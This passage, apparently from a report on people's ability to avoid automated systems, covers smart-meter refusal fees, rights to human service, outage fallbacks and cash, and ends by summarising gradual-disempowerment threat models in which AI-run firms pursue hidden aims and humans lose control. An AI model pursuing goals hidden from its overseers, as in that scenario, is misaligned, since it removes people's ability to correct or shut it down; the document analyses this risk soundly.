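Of the 51,599 paying customers on the scheme, 22,275 had asked to join. BGE had enrolled the other 29,324, or 57%, because it couldn't reach their meters and they hadn't responded to a 15-step series of letters, calls and visits. They lived mainly in the poorest parts of Baltimore and its surroundings. Even after the cut, a household enrolled this way could pay $141 in its first year ($75 plus twelve payments of $5.50).

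These households also lowered the fee for everyone else on the scheme. The customers who had actively refused were only about 1.8% of the total, and their fee would have been well above $5.50 if they had shared the fixed costs alone. An uptake figure like 4.1% is a poor measure of how many people want to avoid a technology, because it also counts people who didn't open the letter.

Commissioner Harold Williams dissented. He wanted no fee and pointed to Vermont, whose legislature had banned such charges. Commissioner Anne Hoskins accepted the new fee but wanted more protection for households that BGE had enrolled by default.

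A BGE tariff sheet in force from January 2025, published with older sheets in BGE (2014), still lists the fee as $75 plus $5.50 a month. BGE now gives customers longer to change their minds, and cancels the charges if they agree to a smart meter before the end of the fifth following billing cycle.

Customers without a smart meter pay the fee and can't use tariffs that charge less at times of day when demand is low. In 2014 they also missed out on a BGE rebate of $1.25 for each kilowatt-hour saved on days of very high demand. A household that could have saved four kilowatt-hours on each of five such days would have missed out on $25.

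### Why the fee varies so much

Other American companies charge very different amounts to customers who refuse a smart meter. California's regulator, the CPUC, proposed an initial fee of $75 and then $10 a month, or $10 and then $5 a month for poorer households. Under *Electric Schedule E-SOP* (2025), the tariff of the large Californian company PG&E, the monthly charge ends after three years. In Maine, Central Maine Power's *Smart Meters* lists an initial fee of $40 and then $19.63 a month, with a possible discount for low-income customers.

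| Company | Total cost of refusing for ten years |
| --- | --- |
| PG&E, low-income rate | $190 |
| PG&E, ordinary rate | $435 |
| BGE | $735 |
| Central Maine Power | about $2,400 |

These totals assume that today's fees don't change. The twelvefold range comes partly from regulators' different decisions about how long a person should keep paying and whether poorer people should pay less, not just from the cost of sending someone to read a meter.

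Manual service can also be much cheaper if customers accept a slightly worse version. Alliant Energy, which supplies parts of the Midwest, reads such meters only twice a year, estimates the other ten bills and charges $4.06 a month. It also offers a smart meter that transmits just one reading a month, at no extra charge, which may satisfy people whose main worry is detailed tracking.

Forecasts of how many people will refuse a meter have been wrong in both directions. Maryland expected too few refusals, while the CPUC found that California's companies had expected too many and so greatly overestimated the costs. These errors are a reason to put little confidence in forecasts of how many people will turn down AI agents.

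Maine's highest court has settled whether companies may charge at all, according to the State of Maine's *Smart Meter Info*. In Missouri, residents have had a right to refuse a smart meter since July 2026, and a company may charge no more than $125 to remove one, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

### People who can't and people who won't

Laws on offline services usually protect people who cannot use the digital version. Many others can use it but prefer not to, and official statistics rarely separate the two groups.

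*The EU is digital by default, but human by right* (Prajapati, 2026) collects figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. About 4% of Europeans have never used the internet, and 93% used it weekly in 2025. But 40% lacked basic digital skills, meaning the ability to do at least one simple task in each of five areas, such as finding information or staying safe online. The share with these skills ranges from 32% in Romania to 84% in the Netherlands.

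The British government's 2025 digital inclusion plan put the number of people living offline at about 1.6 million. In London, around 270,000 people have no internet access and two million more have very limited digital engagement, according to *Fair Access to Healthcare in a Digital World* (2026), by the think tank Demos. Together they make up about a quarter of the city's population. Demos worries that these patients will lose access to care as the health service makes its app the main way to reach services.

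Denmark's figures come closest to separating people who can't use digital services from people who don't want to. *Numbers and Statistics*, from the Danish Agency for Digital Government, reports that 98% of people aged 15 to 89 had used the internet in the past three months, but only 75% prefer to deal with the authorities digitally. A survey report from the same agency (2025) found that 94% deal with them digitally. At least 19% of the population therefore use digital public services without saying that they prefer them. Some of these people probably have no strong feelings, but the group is about three times as large as the 6% who don't use the services.

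Non-use rises steeply in old age. Among people aged 75 to 84 it is 19%, and among those aged 85 to 89 it is 46%. Only part of this group has a formal exemption from the digital mailbox:

| Age | Non-users with an exemption | Non-users without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 to 84 | 9% of the age group | 10% |
| 85 to 89 | 29% | 17% |

A factsheet by the Agency for Digital Government (2025) suggests that relatives act for some non-users who have no exemption, for instance under a digital power of attorney. People who use the digital services also rely on others. In survey results published by Ældre Sagen (2026), 17% of Danes had needed help with public digital services or the mailbox in the past year. The figure was 33% among those aged 85 to 89, and people aged 15 to 24 also needed more help than average. The help came mostly from family and friends.

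Much of the help that government staff used to give in person now evidently comes from relatives at home, at no cost to the government. Averages understate how much people without a capable relative lose when a counter closes.

### Spain's right to speak to a person

In 2022 Carlos San Juan, a 78-year-old retired doctor, started a petition against poor counter service at Spanish banks. Prajapati reports that more than 600,000 people signed. The banks offered a voluntary protocol, and a wider law followed in December 2025.

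The law covers all companies that provide water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecoms and financial services, though the last two mainly follow their own rules. It also covers any other consumer business with at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in annual sales or a balance sheet above €43 million. Any customer can use the right to a person just by asking, regardless of age, disability or computer skills.

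When a customer contacts such a company by telephone or online, it must let them request a person at any point in the conversation. That person must answer in real time and identify themselves. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor, who must take over within three minutes or call back the same working day. The company can't end a call because the wait is long. Customers aged 65 or over and those with disabilities get priority on the telephone.

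The speed target allows longer waits than it seems to. Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "on average". Suppose 100 people ask, and the company leaves the slowest five out of the calculation. If 80 of the rest wait one minute and 15 wait 13 minutes, the average is 2.9 minutes and the company meets the target.

The right is also limited to questions, complaints and problems, including cancelling a contract or changing a tariff. It doesn't cover the initial purchase. The employee needs suitable training, and the company has to give specific reasons if it turns a complaint down. But the article on personal attention doesn't require that the employee have the power to overrule the company's software, so the person a customer reaches may only be able to repeat what the software decided.

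Another clause treats any marketing that software has tailored to an individual consumer as unfair, unless the company discloses which factors it used. This clause may matter more as AI spreads.

It is less clear how far the law binds the state. One article applies it to central government, but the preamble limits this to cases where a public body sells services as a business would. Prajapati reads the law as covering companies and not the state. Somebody disputing a tax bill probably has to rely on other rules. A Catalan law in BOE (2025), the Spanish official gazette, goes further for the region's own offices by banning compulsory appointments, so people can walk in without one.

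Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to the law firm Monlex (2026), so nobody can yet say whether they comply. Evidence should come faster than usual because companies must measure their performance, pay for an outside audit (every year, in most cases) and publish the results. They also bear the burden of proving that they complied, so customers don't have to record how long they waited.

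### Danish exemptions and the European wallet

Denmark, by contrast, requires everyone who can use digital self-service to do so in the areas where the law mandates it. The authority must give people who can't another way to complete the task. Accepted reasons include a disability, poor digital skills, language difficulties and being unable to get the national electronic ID.

The exemption has become easier to use. Since June 2023, people exempt from the digital mailbox have also been exempt from many online self-services and only have to mention their mailbox exemption. To get that first exemption, Copenhagen residents must still book an appointment and sign a statement that they meet a qualifying condition, according to the city's *Digital Post* page.

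In the first quarter of 2026, 238,479 Danes were exempt from Digital Post and 4,860,331 were registered, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data*. The exempt were 4.7% of the two groups combined, which is strong evidence that people will use a right of this kind when it is simple and free. The exemption does not help a healthy 40-year-old who distrusts software, unless that person is willing to sign a false statement.

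The EU's digital identity wallet is meant to be optional. Every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026, and governments and companies may not disadvantage people who don't use it. But Prajapati argues that this rule only protects people from having to use the wallet. It doesn't help somebody without a smartphone or a working login, and it doesn't guarantee access to a person. An office with no staff could still treat everyone equally by accepting either the wallet or another website login.

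### Asking a person to review a decision

Other laws let people challenge decisions software makes about them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers a refused loan but almost certainly not the price of a washing machine, so the article gives ordinary shoppers very little protection.

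A company may automate a decision covered by Article 22 if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if another law allows it, or if the person explicitly agrees. In the first and third cases, the person can still demand that a human step in, hear their side and reconsider. Article 22 therefore gives many customers a right to appeal only after they have gone through the automated system.

Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could ask an employee to approve every refusal and then argue that the article no longer applies. Courts have resisted this argument. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that the human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a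 credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. ESMA's view of the trader with the approve button rests on similar reasoning. These cases show that determined people can enforce the right, though going to court is very expensive.

California's new rules define human involvement more precisely. They apply to larger businesses that use software to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such software must comply by 1 January 2027.

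Californians can in principle refuse an automated decision. But a business can deny the request if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result, and there are further exceptions for hiring and university admissions. Many businesses will presumably prefer to offer appeals, because only some people who get a bad result complain, while a right to refuse would require staff for everyone who asked in advance.

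The best evidence of what happens to such rules in practice comes from New York City. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain hiring algorithms have had to publish an audit for racial and sex bias and notify candidates. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, although the employer doesn't have to provide one.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law covers only software that largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is breaking the law, uses no algorithm, or uses one that it considers exempt. The researchers call this "null compliance".

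Official enforcement added little. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The agency had received two complaints in two years, but candidates are unlikely to complain about an algorithm if nobody has told them it exists.

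| Rule | Who can use it | What the human must be able to do | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain's customer service law | Any customer of a covered company | Answer in real time | None before 2027 |
| Danish exemptions | People unable to use digital services | Provide another way to do the task | 238,479 exempt from the mailbox |
| EU identity wallet | Anyone without the wallet | Nothing | None yet |
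| Article 22 | People facing a significant, fully automated decision | Reconsider it | A few court cases |
| California's rules | Residents facing a significant automated decision | Understand and change it | None before 2027 |
| New York City's hiring law | Job candidates | Nothing | 18 audits at 391 employers |

The Danish right is by far the most visibly used. People can claim it without having to discover that software made a decision, and they need to claim it only once. Rights that depend on a company disclosing its automation seem much weaker, which will be a problem for anyone who wants to know whether they are making a deal with an AI agent.

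### Whether everyone should pay for a few

Companies object that a legal right to deal with a person makes all customers pay for the habits of a minority. The objection has some force. Maryland's consumer advocate, whose job is to defend households, argued that people who accepted a smart meter shouldn't pay any of the costs of those who refused.

The cost per person was small, though. BGE had about 1.26 million customers, so if it had spread the $7.16 million cost over all of them, each would have paid about $5.70 in total up to July 2015. Denmark's 150 million kroner for postal deliveries in 2023 came to about 25 kroner per resident. These figures suggest that the cost to the majority can be quite small, but they don't show that it would be for a service that needs far more staff, such as a bank counter in every village.

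Spreading the cost also stops the spiral, because the fixed cost per head then hardly depends on how many people use the service. But it creates a new risk that a free service will attract people who don't value it much and that the company will have less reason to run it cheaply.

A fee is easier to defend for people who could use the digital service and choose not to, because they get something they want and the price makes them consider how much they want it. It is much harder to defend for the Baltimore households that paid because nobody had managed to reach them. California's lower rate for poorer customers and Denmark's free exemption for people who can't cope with the digital service each address part of this problem.

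Refusers can also fairly object to paying twice. While BGE was charging customers for keeping an old meter, it was asking the regulator to let it recover the cost of smart meters through its general rates, which those customers also pay. If a company's savings from automation go to its shareholders or to the customers who accept it, those who refuse bear the cost of the change and get little of the benefit.

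## Manual fallbacks when automated systems fail

Bank counters, paper forms and banknotes may be worth keeping if people can switch to them when an automated system fails, even though they look expensive on ordinary days, when few people use them. Several failures in financial markets and shops since 2010 have tested whether people can make that switch.

| Failure | What people did by hand | How much business continued | Time to recovery |
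| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American share prices, May 2010 | Some dealers set prices themselves | Trading grew, but at absurd prices | Under an hour |
| Chicago farm futures, April 2014 | Brokers shouted orders on the floor | Most of it in some markets, too little in grain | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| ION's trade-processing software, January 2023 | Brokers' staff processed trades | Unknown | Over a month for some reports |
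| Spanish electricity, April 2025 | Shoppers paid cash | 45% of card payments, plus an unknown amount of cash | Up to a day |
| Asahi's ordering system, September 2025 | Staff took orders by telephone and fax | Over 90% of beer sales and about 60% of soft drink sales in October | About two months |
| Chicago futures, November 2025 | Almost nothing | Almost none | 10 to 11 hours |

### When dealers stopped buying

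On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what traders now call the flash crash. The crash began in the E-Mini, the S&P 500 futures contract. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes how staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures, reconstructed the event.

At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started selling 75,000 contracts through a program with no limit on price or time. That morning, traders had been offering to buy about 100,000 contracts in total. By 2:40 that total had fallen to 15,000, and a few minutes later to about 1,000. The spread stayed narrow even as the price fell, so anyone watching only the best prices would have had little warning.

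The trouble then spread to individual shares. Some dealers' programs shut down automatically because prices were moving too fast, and staff had to decide whether to carry on. Many stopped, and told investigators that they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% at one point, and buyers across the whole market were offering less than $25 million for them. A minute later the shares were down 36%, and within another five minutes they had risen by more than 25%.

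The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) says that some dealers switched to manual trading but could cover only some of their usual securities because volume had risen almost tenfold.

Small investors who wanted to sell immediately were badly exposed. Suppose someone sold 100 shares that had been trading at $40:

1. The broker sent the order to a wholesaler, which on a normal day would have bought the shares itself.
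2. The wholesaler passed the order to an exchange, as many did that afternoon.
3. The buyers near $40 had withdrawn. The only bid left was for one cent, posted by a dealer who had a duty to quote some price and never expected anyone to accept it.
4. The exchange matched the order at one cent, so the customer received $1 instead of $4,000.

Many of these investors sold that afternoon because of stop-loss orders they had placed earlier, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, estimated that the crash set off more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders in half an hour. If each order had sold at 10% below the day's closing price, the owners would have lost over $200 million.

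The exchanges cancelled trades that were at least 60% away from the price at 2:40, which covered 286 securities according to SEC testimony. If a stock was at $40 at 2:40, the person who sold it at one cent would have got the shares back, but somebody who sold at $20 would not, because that price was only 50% away. Procter & Gamble's sellers did not qualify either, because its price never fell by 60%. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many trades at badly depressed prices stood.

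A person trading by hand could have avoided this with a limit order, such as one to sell at no less than $38. Such orders often did poorly in the evidence from ordinary days, but that afternoon they were much safer than orders to trade immediately.

Prices in the E-Mini began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Regulators later introduced longer pauses for individual shares, at first whenever a price moved 10% within five minutes. A pause is easier for people to handle than taking over from the machines, because they have time to check whether a price is real and don't have to trade at the machines' speed.

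### Three outages in Chicago

CME, the Chicago futures exchange, has had several serious outages, and each time its trading floor was less able to help. During an early five-hour outage, a large share of trading moved from screens to the pits, according to Finextra's *Traders head for the pits as Globex falls over*.

On 8 April 2014 electronic trading stopped in 31 agricultural markets, as Damouni and Polansek (2014) report in *Faulty technology triggered CME trading outage*. Grain trading was normally about 95% electronic. Orders poured into the pits, and some went unfilled because there were too few brokers, according to Reuters' *CME Group trading outage exposes weakened trading floor* (2014). P.J. Quaid, a broker in corn options, moved to the corn futures pit to help customers who had nobody else on the floor.

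The pits did better in some markets than in others. The Star's *Lessons from CME trading outage* (2014) carried an analysis that found floor traders had largely succeeded in replacing the machines. *CME vows to keep trading pits open if electronic platform fails* (kbit, 2014), a news story reposted on a traders' forum, describes the same analysis but limits the success to "some markets".

The exchange sets a settlement price each day to calculate each trader's gains and losses. Corn for December delivery settled at a misleading $5.13 a bushel, although no trade that day had been above $5.10. The exchange had relied on a few pit trades that priced December corn the same as July corn, when July had recently cost about three cents more.

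One corn contract covers 5,000 bushels. A farmer who had sold ten contracts to lock in a price would have owed at least $1,500 more that evening than any actual trade justified. December corn settled lower the next day, so the farmer would have got the money back, but would first have had to find the cash overnight.

A grain traders' association wanted CME to close the trading pits whenever electronic trading failed, so that nobody had better access. Terry Duffy, CME's executive chairman, replied that most traders could reach the pits through a broker. Those who could trade were glad to, which is a good reason to keep a partial fallback open. But the corn price also affected people who couldn't get an order in. CME might have avoided much of this problem by keeping the pits open and basing the settlement price on trades from before the outage.

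By November 2025 CME had closed nearly all its trading pits. Late on Thanksgiving Day, the cooling failed at the data centre that runs its markets, and trading stopped in futures on shares, bonds, oil and gold. Brokers had no live prices, and many were reluctant to trade without them, according to Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME suffers multi-hour disruption* (2025). Some brokers withdrew products and others relied on their own price estimates, according to Liimatainen's *What the CME Outage Teaches Us About Modern Markets* (2025).

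Investors could still trade some related assets during the outage. James Athey, a fund manager, traded American government bonds directly but found fewer offers and wider spreads, as Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*. The outage came at the end of the month and delayed many investors who needed to replace expiring contracts. The delay would probably have cost them more on a busier day.

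CME had an automated backup near New York but didn't switch to it, because it expected the problem to be brief. The data centre's owner had told customers about emerging problems early that morning, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). The owner later blamed staff and contractors for not following the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). People couldn't replace the market by hand, but they could have prevented or shortened the failure.

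### Trade processing and beer orders

People coped for longer when the work could wait a few hours. On 31 January 2023 criminals attacked ION, a company whose software helps brokers handle futures trades. The exchanges kept running, so customers could still trade. After each trade, brokers had to record it, assign it to the right account and work out what the customer owed.

After a ransomware attack on ION Group, its large customers in America and Europe processed trades by hand, with major delays, according to TechRadar's *ION Group ransomware attack affects trading across the world* (2023). Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the attack affected 42 clients. Nobody seems to have published the share of trades these clients processed on time.

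Brokers bore most of the extra work, but the delays also affected people who had never heard of ION. The CFTC (2023) announced within days that the attack was affecting some firms' reports to the agency. More than a month later, the agency was still catching up on a weekly report that traders use to see who holds which kinds of contract.

On 29 September 2025, a ransomware attack disabled the system that Asahi, one of Japan's largest drinks companies, used for its domestic orders and deliveries. The company could still brew beer, but it couldn't easily tell who had ordered it or where to send it. Staff took orders by telephone and fax, wrote them down and arranged deliveries themselves.

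Asahi's beer sales in October were still more than 90% of the previous year's, while soft drink sales were about 60%. The company focused on a few popular products at first, which probably helped the beer business more. The monthly figures don't show how little it shipped in the first few days. Electronic ordering returned in early December.

Asahi lost sales, and some bars and shops ran short of its products. Rival brewers gained customers, but several had to limit deliveries because they couldn't meet the extra demand. Like the brokers that used ION, Asahi kept its most urgent work going and let its reporting fall behind, postponing its financial results.

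### Paying without electricity in Spain

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. Power returned to some areas by late afternoon and to others in the early hours of the next day. *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) compares payments that day with those on a similar Monday three weeks earlier.

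The number of card transactions fell by about 55%. At small shops the fall exceeded 80% at the worst moments, while large shops were doing almost normal business in the early afternoon. Many large shops had generators, and some could take card payments offline. In an offline payment, the shop's terminal checks that the chip is genuine and the PIN is correct without contacting the bank. The bank must have allowed this in advance and set a maximum amount on the card.

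Many shops closed because they couldn't run their computers, scales or kitchens. Payment terminals weren't the main obstacle at small shops, since a terminal's battery generally lasts about a day in normal use. Cash would have helped a shop that could still serve customers by daylight, but not a restaurant with an electric cooker.

During the power cut, cash machines were little use to people who had no banknotes. Fewer than 4% of the machines had another power source, and even those needed a working network. Most of the others had only enough battery power to shut down safely, typically 10 to 20 minutes. González Constán (2026), in *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, reports that some machines ran out of banknotes and others stopped working with money still inside.

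González Constán, who works in the Spanish central bank's cash department, argues that cash got people through the power cut. It plainly worked for many of them, but cash payments leave no central record, so nobody knows how much of the lost card spending they replaced. Spain was also well prepared in one respect. In 2025, 57% of people there used cash every day in shops and similar places, so many had some on them when the power went out.

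CaixaBank Research studied its customers' card payments and cash withdrawals and found that household spending fell by 34% that day. This measure fell less than card transactions, which dropped by 55%, partly because it covers more kinds of payment. Some people bought things later. Carta and Moreno Azofra (2025) found in *28A* that card spending was 14% above normal the next day and 37% above normal the day after.

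The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025) reports that Spain lost about 15% of a normal day's spending, even after people caught up on delayed purchases. Restaurants and bars bore much of the loss, since few people make up for a missed meal by eating out more the next day. CaixaBank Research estimates from card data that their takings fell by 57%.

The large shops did well mainly because they had backup machines. For a failure that lasts hours, a generator and an offline terminal may keep more business going than a manual procedure can. But small shops often can't afford a generator, and an offline terminal still depends on banks setting up their customers' cards in advance.

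### Capacity, prices and skill

A manual fallback that normally handles 5% of business has to do 20 times its usual work to replace the rest, and the smaller its normal share, the larger the increase. The percentages below come mostly from the earlier evidence on trading floors and cash.

| Fallback | Normal share | Growth needed to handle everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash in euro area shops, 2026 | 44% | 2.3 times |
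| Cash in person in the United States, 2025 | 20% | 5 times |
| Grain pits in Chicago, 2014 | 5% | 20 times |
| Cash in Swedish shops, 2025 | 5% | 20 times |
| CME's futures pits, 2015 | 1% | 100 times |

A society rarely needs a manual fallback for every transaction. In a blackout, people can put off buying a sofa but not insulin, so the fallback may only have to handle urgent purchases. Cash payments can also expand more easily than floor trading, because any cashier can take a banknote, while a floor broker needs years of experience. However, the number of notes and coins already in wallets and tills limits how much people can pay in cash.

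People also need a price they can trust. Asahi's staff could take an order by telephone because the company had agreed prices with its customers, and a Spanish shopkeeper could read the price on a label. Futures brokers in November 2025 had only the last price, which was out of date within minutes, and anyone who traded on it might have been dealing with somebody better informed.

Selling manually when software fails could become harder if shops change their prices constantly or let AI agents negotiate with each customer. A shop with no standard price would have to invent one. Printing a simple price list each morning would be a cheap precaution.

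Skill disappears more slowly than equipment, and managers may not notice the loss. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains that operators who hand routine work to a machine get less practice, yet have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. In 2014, the Chicago pits still had traders who could move to an unfamiliar pit and trade. John Lothian News' *Pit closures = corn, soybean market instability, trader says* reports that one of them, Quaid, had 24 years of experience in the corn options pit, which no emergency manual could replace.

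Customers can lose skills too. Someone whose agent has chosen their insurance for ten years may not know what cover they have or which questions to ask by phone. This is less of a problem with groceries, which most people could buy again without training.

### Why Sweden wants cash in daily use

The Riksbank argues that cash must work in normal times if it is to work in a crisis. Shops keep change in the till because customers pay with banknotes every day. Security firms employ drivers and counting staff because shops and banks need regular deliveries. If daily use stops, the shops have no change and the firms have no drivers, even if the central bank still has plenty of notes in its vault.

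This is the main emergency argument for Sweden's cash law. A government could instead store banknotes and train reserve staff, as it stores fuel or vaccines. That might cost less than making shops handle cash every day, but people would discover any faults only during an exercise or a real failure. Daily use tests every step of the process, including whether customers remember to carry money.

The Riksbank also advises households to keep 1,000 kronor (roughly €90) in cash for each adult. Swedish authorities ask households to be able to manage for a week in a crisis, so this comes to about 143 kronor a day. That should buy basic food but would leave little for petrol or a large chemist's bill. González Constán reports that authorities in several countries give similar advice, suggesting €70 to €100 for each household member, or enough for 72 hours of essentials.

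People need to withdraw this money before anything goes wrong. Suppose a town has 20,000 adults and three working cash machines, and each withdrawal takes a minute. If everyone waited until the card system failed, the machines would need more than four and a half days of continuous use to serve them all, even if they never ran out of notes.

But storing cash at home does not keep it in daily use. In a Spanish survey reported in Particle News' *Digital Payments Take Lead as Spain's Blackout Spurs Fresh Support for Cash*, 35% of people kept more banknotes at home after the blackout, but the share who used cash as their main way of paying had fallen to 30%, from 46% in 2022. According to Hispanidad's report on what appears to be the same survey, 93% wanted a guaranteed right to pay in cash.

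The Riksbank's advice therefore works best if people also spend some cash routinely. A household could use its stored notes for the weekly shopping and then replace them, as people do with tinned food. A few cash purchases a month would help it keep the habit, but many households would have to do this to make much difference to a shop.

### How long people could keep going

Journalists and regulators mostly write about dramatic failures. Nobody investigates when a shop's card terminal stops for an hour and the owner writes receipts by hand, so the known cases may make manual fallbacks look worse than they are. But some companies have reason to hide a failed fallback, which would have the opposite effect. The known cases can therefore show what goes wrong and why, but not how likely a fallback is to work.

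Most of them were also short, and small delays add up. Suppose staff can process 80% of each day's orders by hand. After 20 working days they are four days behind. If the restored system can then handle 110% of a normal day's work, it needs another 40 working days to clear the backlog. A manual procedure that seems adequate in the first week can therefore leave a backlog that lasts for months.

A long failure also uses up the reserves that make a short one bearable. Staff can work late for a few days, a generator can run until its fuel is gone, and 1,000 kronor can buy a week of basic food. Asahi kept going for two months partly because its telephones, banks and delivery companies were still working. If many firms relied on the same AI model and it failed, they would all need extra staff and telephone lines at once.

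A year would also give people time to adapt, which they didn't have in any of the shorter cases. They could print more banknotes, publish fixed prices and hire cashiers, most of whom could learn the job within weeks. Rebuilding a trading floor would be much harder if the experienced brokers had retired, because new brokers would have nobody to learn from.

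## Whether long-run competition removes the choice to stay out

People still do most of the world's work and nearly all of its shopping, so businesses and governments have good reason to deal with them. Some AI researchers expect competition to gradually eliminate that reason. If they are right, cash laws and human clerks could only delay the loss of a non-automated way of living.

### The argument in six steps

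Most of the argument comes from three texts about humanity losing control of its future. They are not about people who want to avoid automated agents, so the last step below goes a little beyond them.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes AI systems that get steadily better at achieving easily measured goals, such as profit or reported satisfaction. People really do get richer for a while, and they disagree about whether anything is wrong. Meanwhile, human reasoning has less and less influence over where society is going.

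In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells the story of a "production web". Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with each other, until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that the firms have harmed consumers. By the time people realise that the firms' aims have drifted from human welfare, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms eventually use up farmland and drinking water.

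Critch tells the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks keep up. The ending is the same each time because the pressure to produce more cheaply doesn't depend on who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group that is walking to a restaurant and will get there even if one member wanders off for a moment.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why institutions might stop serving people even if each AI system does what its owner asks. Economies and governments look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that reason weakens if AI fills these roles.

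Applied to staying out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems become able to do nearly all the work that people do, including running companies.
2. Companies that remove people from their decisions become faster and cheaper than companies that keep them.
3. Rivals have to do the same or lose customers and investors, and countries face similar pressure from other countries.
4. Automated companies trade mostly with each other and need few human workers or customers.
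5. Governments get their revenue and security from AI, so they have less reason to protect their citizens.
6. People who have stayed out can't keep the land, energy and legal protection they need.

| Step | Closest evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AI can do nearly all work | Fast progress in work done on computers, slower progress in physical work | Forecast |
| 2. Removing people pays | Software beat people in many trading experiments, and spreads fell as share trading automated | Evidence, for some markets |
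| 3. Rivals must follow | Nearly all professional share trading uses algorithms, but 41% of currency trading is still not electronic | Mixed evidence |
| 4. Firms stop needing people | Agents place well under 1% of online orders | Forecast |
| 5. Governments stop needing people | States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to citizens | Forecast, with a historical parallel |
| 6. People lose what they need | Distant buyers have sometimes outbid local people for water and food | Forecast, with historical parallels |

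The jump from automated firms to firms that don't need people is the largest. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have stayed at about 60% of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70%. Several waves of automation didn't change the wage share much. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones. Their reasoning is a good reason to take the forecast seriously, but it isn't evidence that the change has begun.

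Competition alone doesn't produce the ending of Critch's story either. A fully automated company whose software followed its shareholders' wishes would still pay them its profits, and they would spend some of the money on food and houses. In the story, the firms' real aims are hidden in trained software that nobody understands, and their boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people. So the argument works only if people also lose control of the software or fail to agree on limits. Christiano wrote in the comments on the 2019 essay that his median expectation was that people would solve this control problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

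### A person, a community and a country

"Nobody will be able to stay out" can mean at least three things:

- A person whose neighbours all use agents can't refuse them without great loss.
- A community can't keep agents out of its members' lives.
- A state can't keep its economy mostly in human hands.

A person acting alone is in the weakest position, since one customer can't cover the fixed costs of a human service. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may come to need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they now need a lawyer to deal with the courts. A community can share the fixed costs of human services, and its members can trade with each other, but it still needs land and something to sell to pay for what it can't make.

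A state can tax automated firms, reserve land and control its borders, but it also competes with other states. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. In one version of Critch's story, countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance.

A country can fall behind others without becoming poorer. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One automates and grows by 10% a year, while the other holds back and grows by 2%. After 30 years, the first economy is about 17 times its original size and the second about 1.8 times, so the second is roughly a tenth as large as the first. If the second country's population hasn't changed, its people are still about 80% richer than they were. They would be outbid for imported oil and would probably lose an arms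 race, but they could live better than before on what they produced themselves. Whether that lasted would depend mainly on whether stronger countries left them alone.

One of the three claims can be true while another is false. A village may be able to stay out when a single resident can't, and a highly automated country may still let some communities live differently. In the same 2019 discussion, Carl Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems take over some countries while people keep control of others, and every country is automated, including its army. A state like that would use AI itself, but it could still protect citizens who wanted to avoid it.

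Christiano said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that once a society has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything will oppose undoing the change. This is a strong argument against expecting to switch an automated economy off, but a household that wants to be left alone doesn't need to do that.

### How prices reach people who have left

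A household can refuse to deal with automated agents and still need things that agents compete for. Suppose a family lives on ten acres, grows its own food and heats its house with its own wood. It earns $6,000 a year selling eggs and furniture to neighbours and spends $3,500 of that on medicine, tools and other things it can't make, which leaves $2,500 for rent or property tax.

Then agents acting for data-centre companies start bidding for land in the area, and the market rent rises from $200 to $1,000 an acre.

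| For ten acres | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual rent | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Market value, at 20 times the rent | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Annual property tax, at 1.5% of value | $600 | $3,000 |

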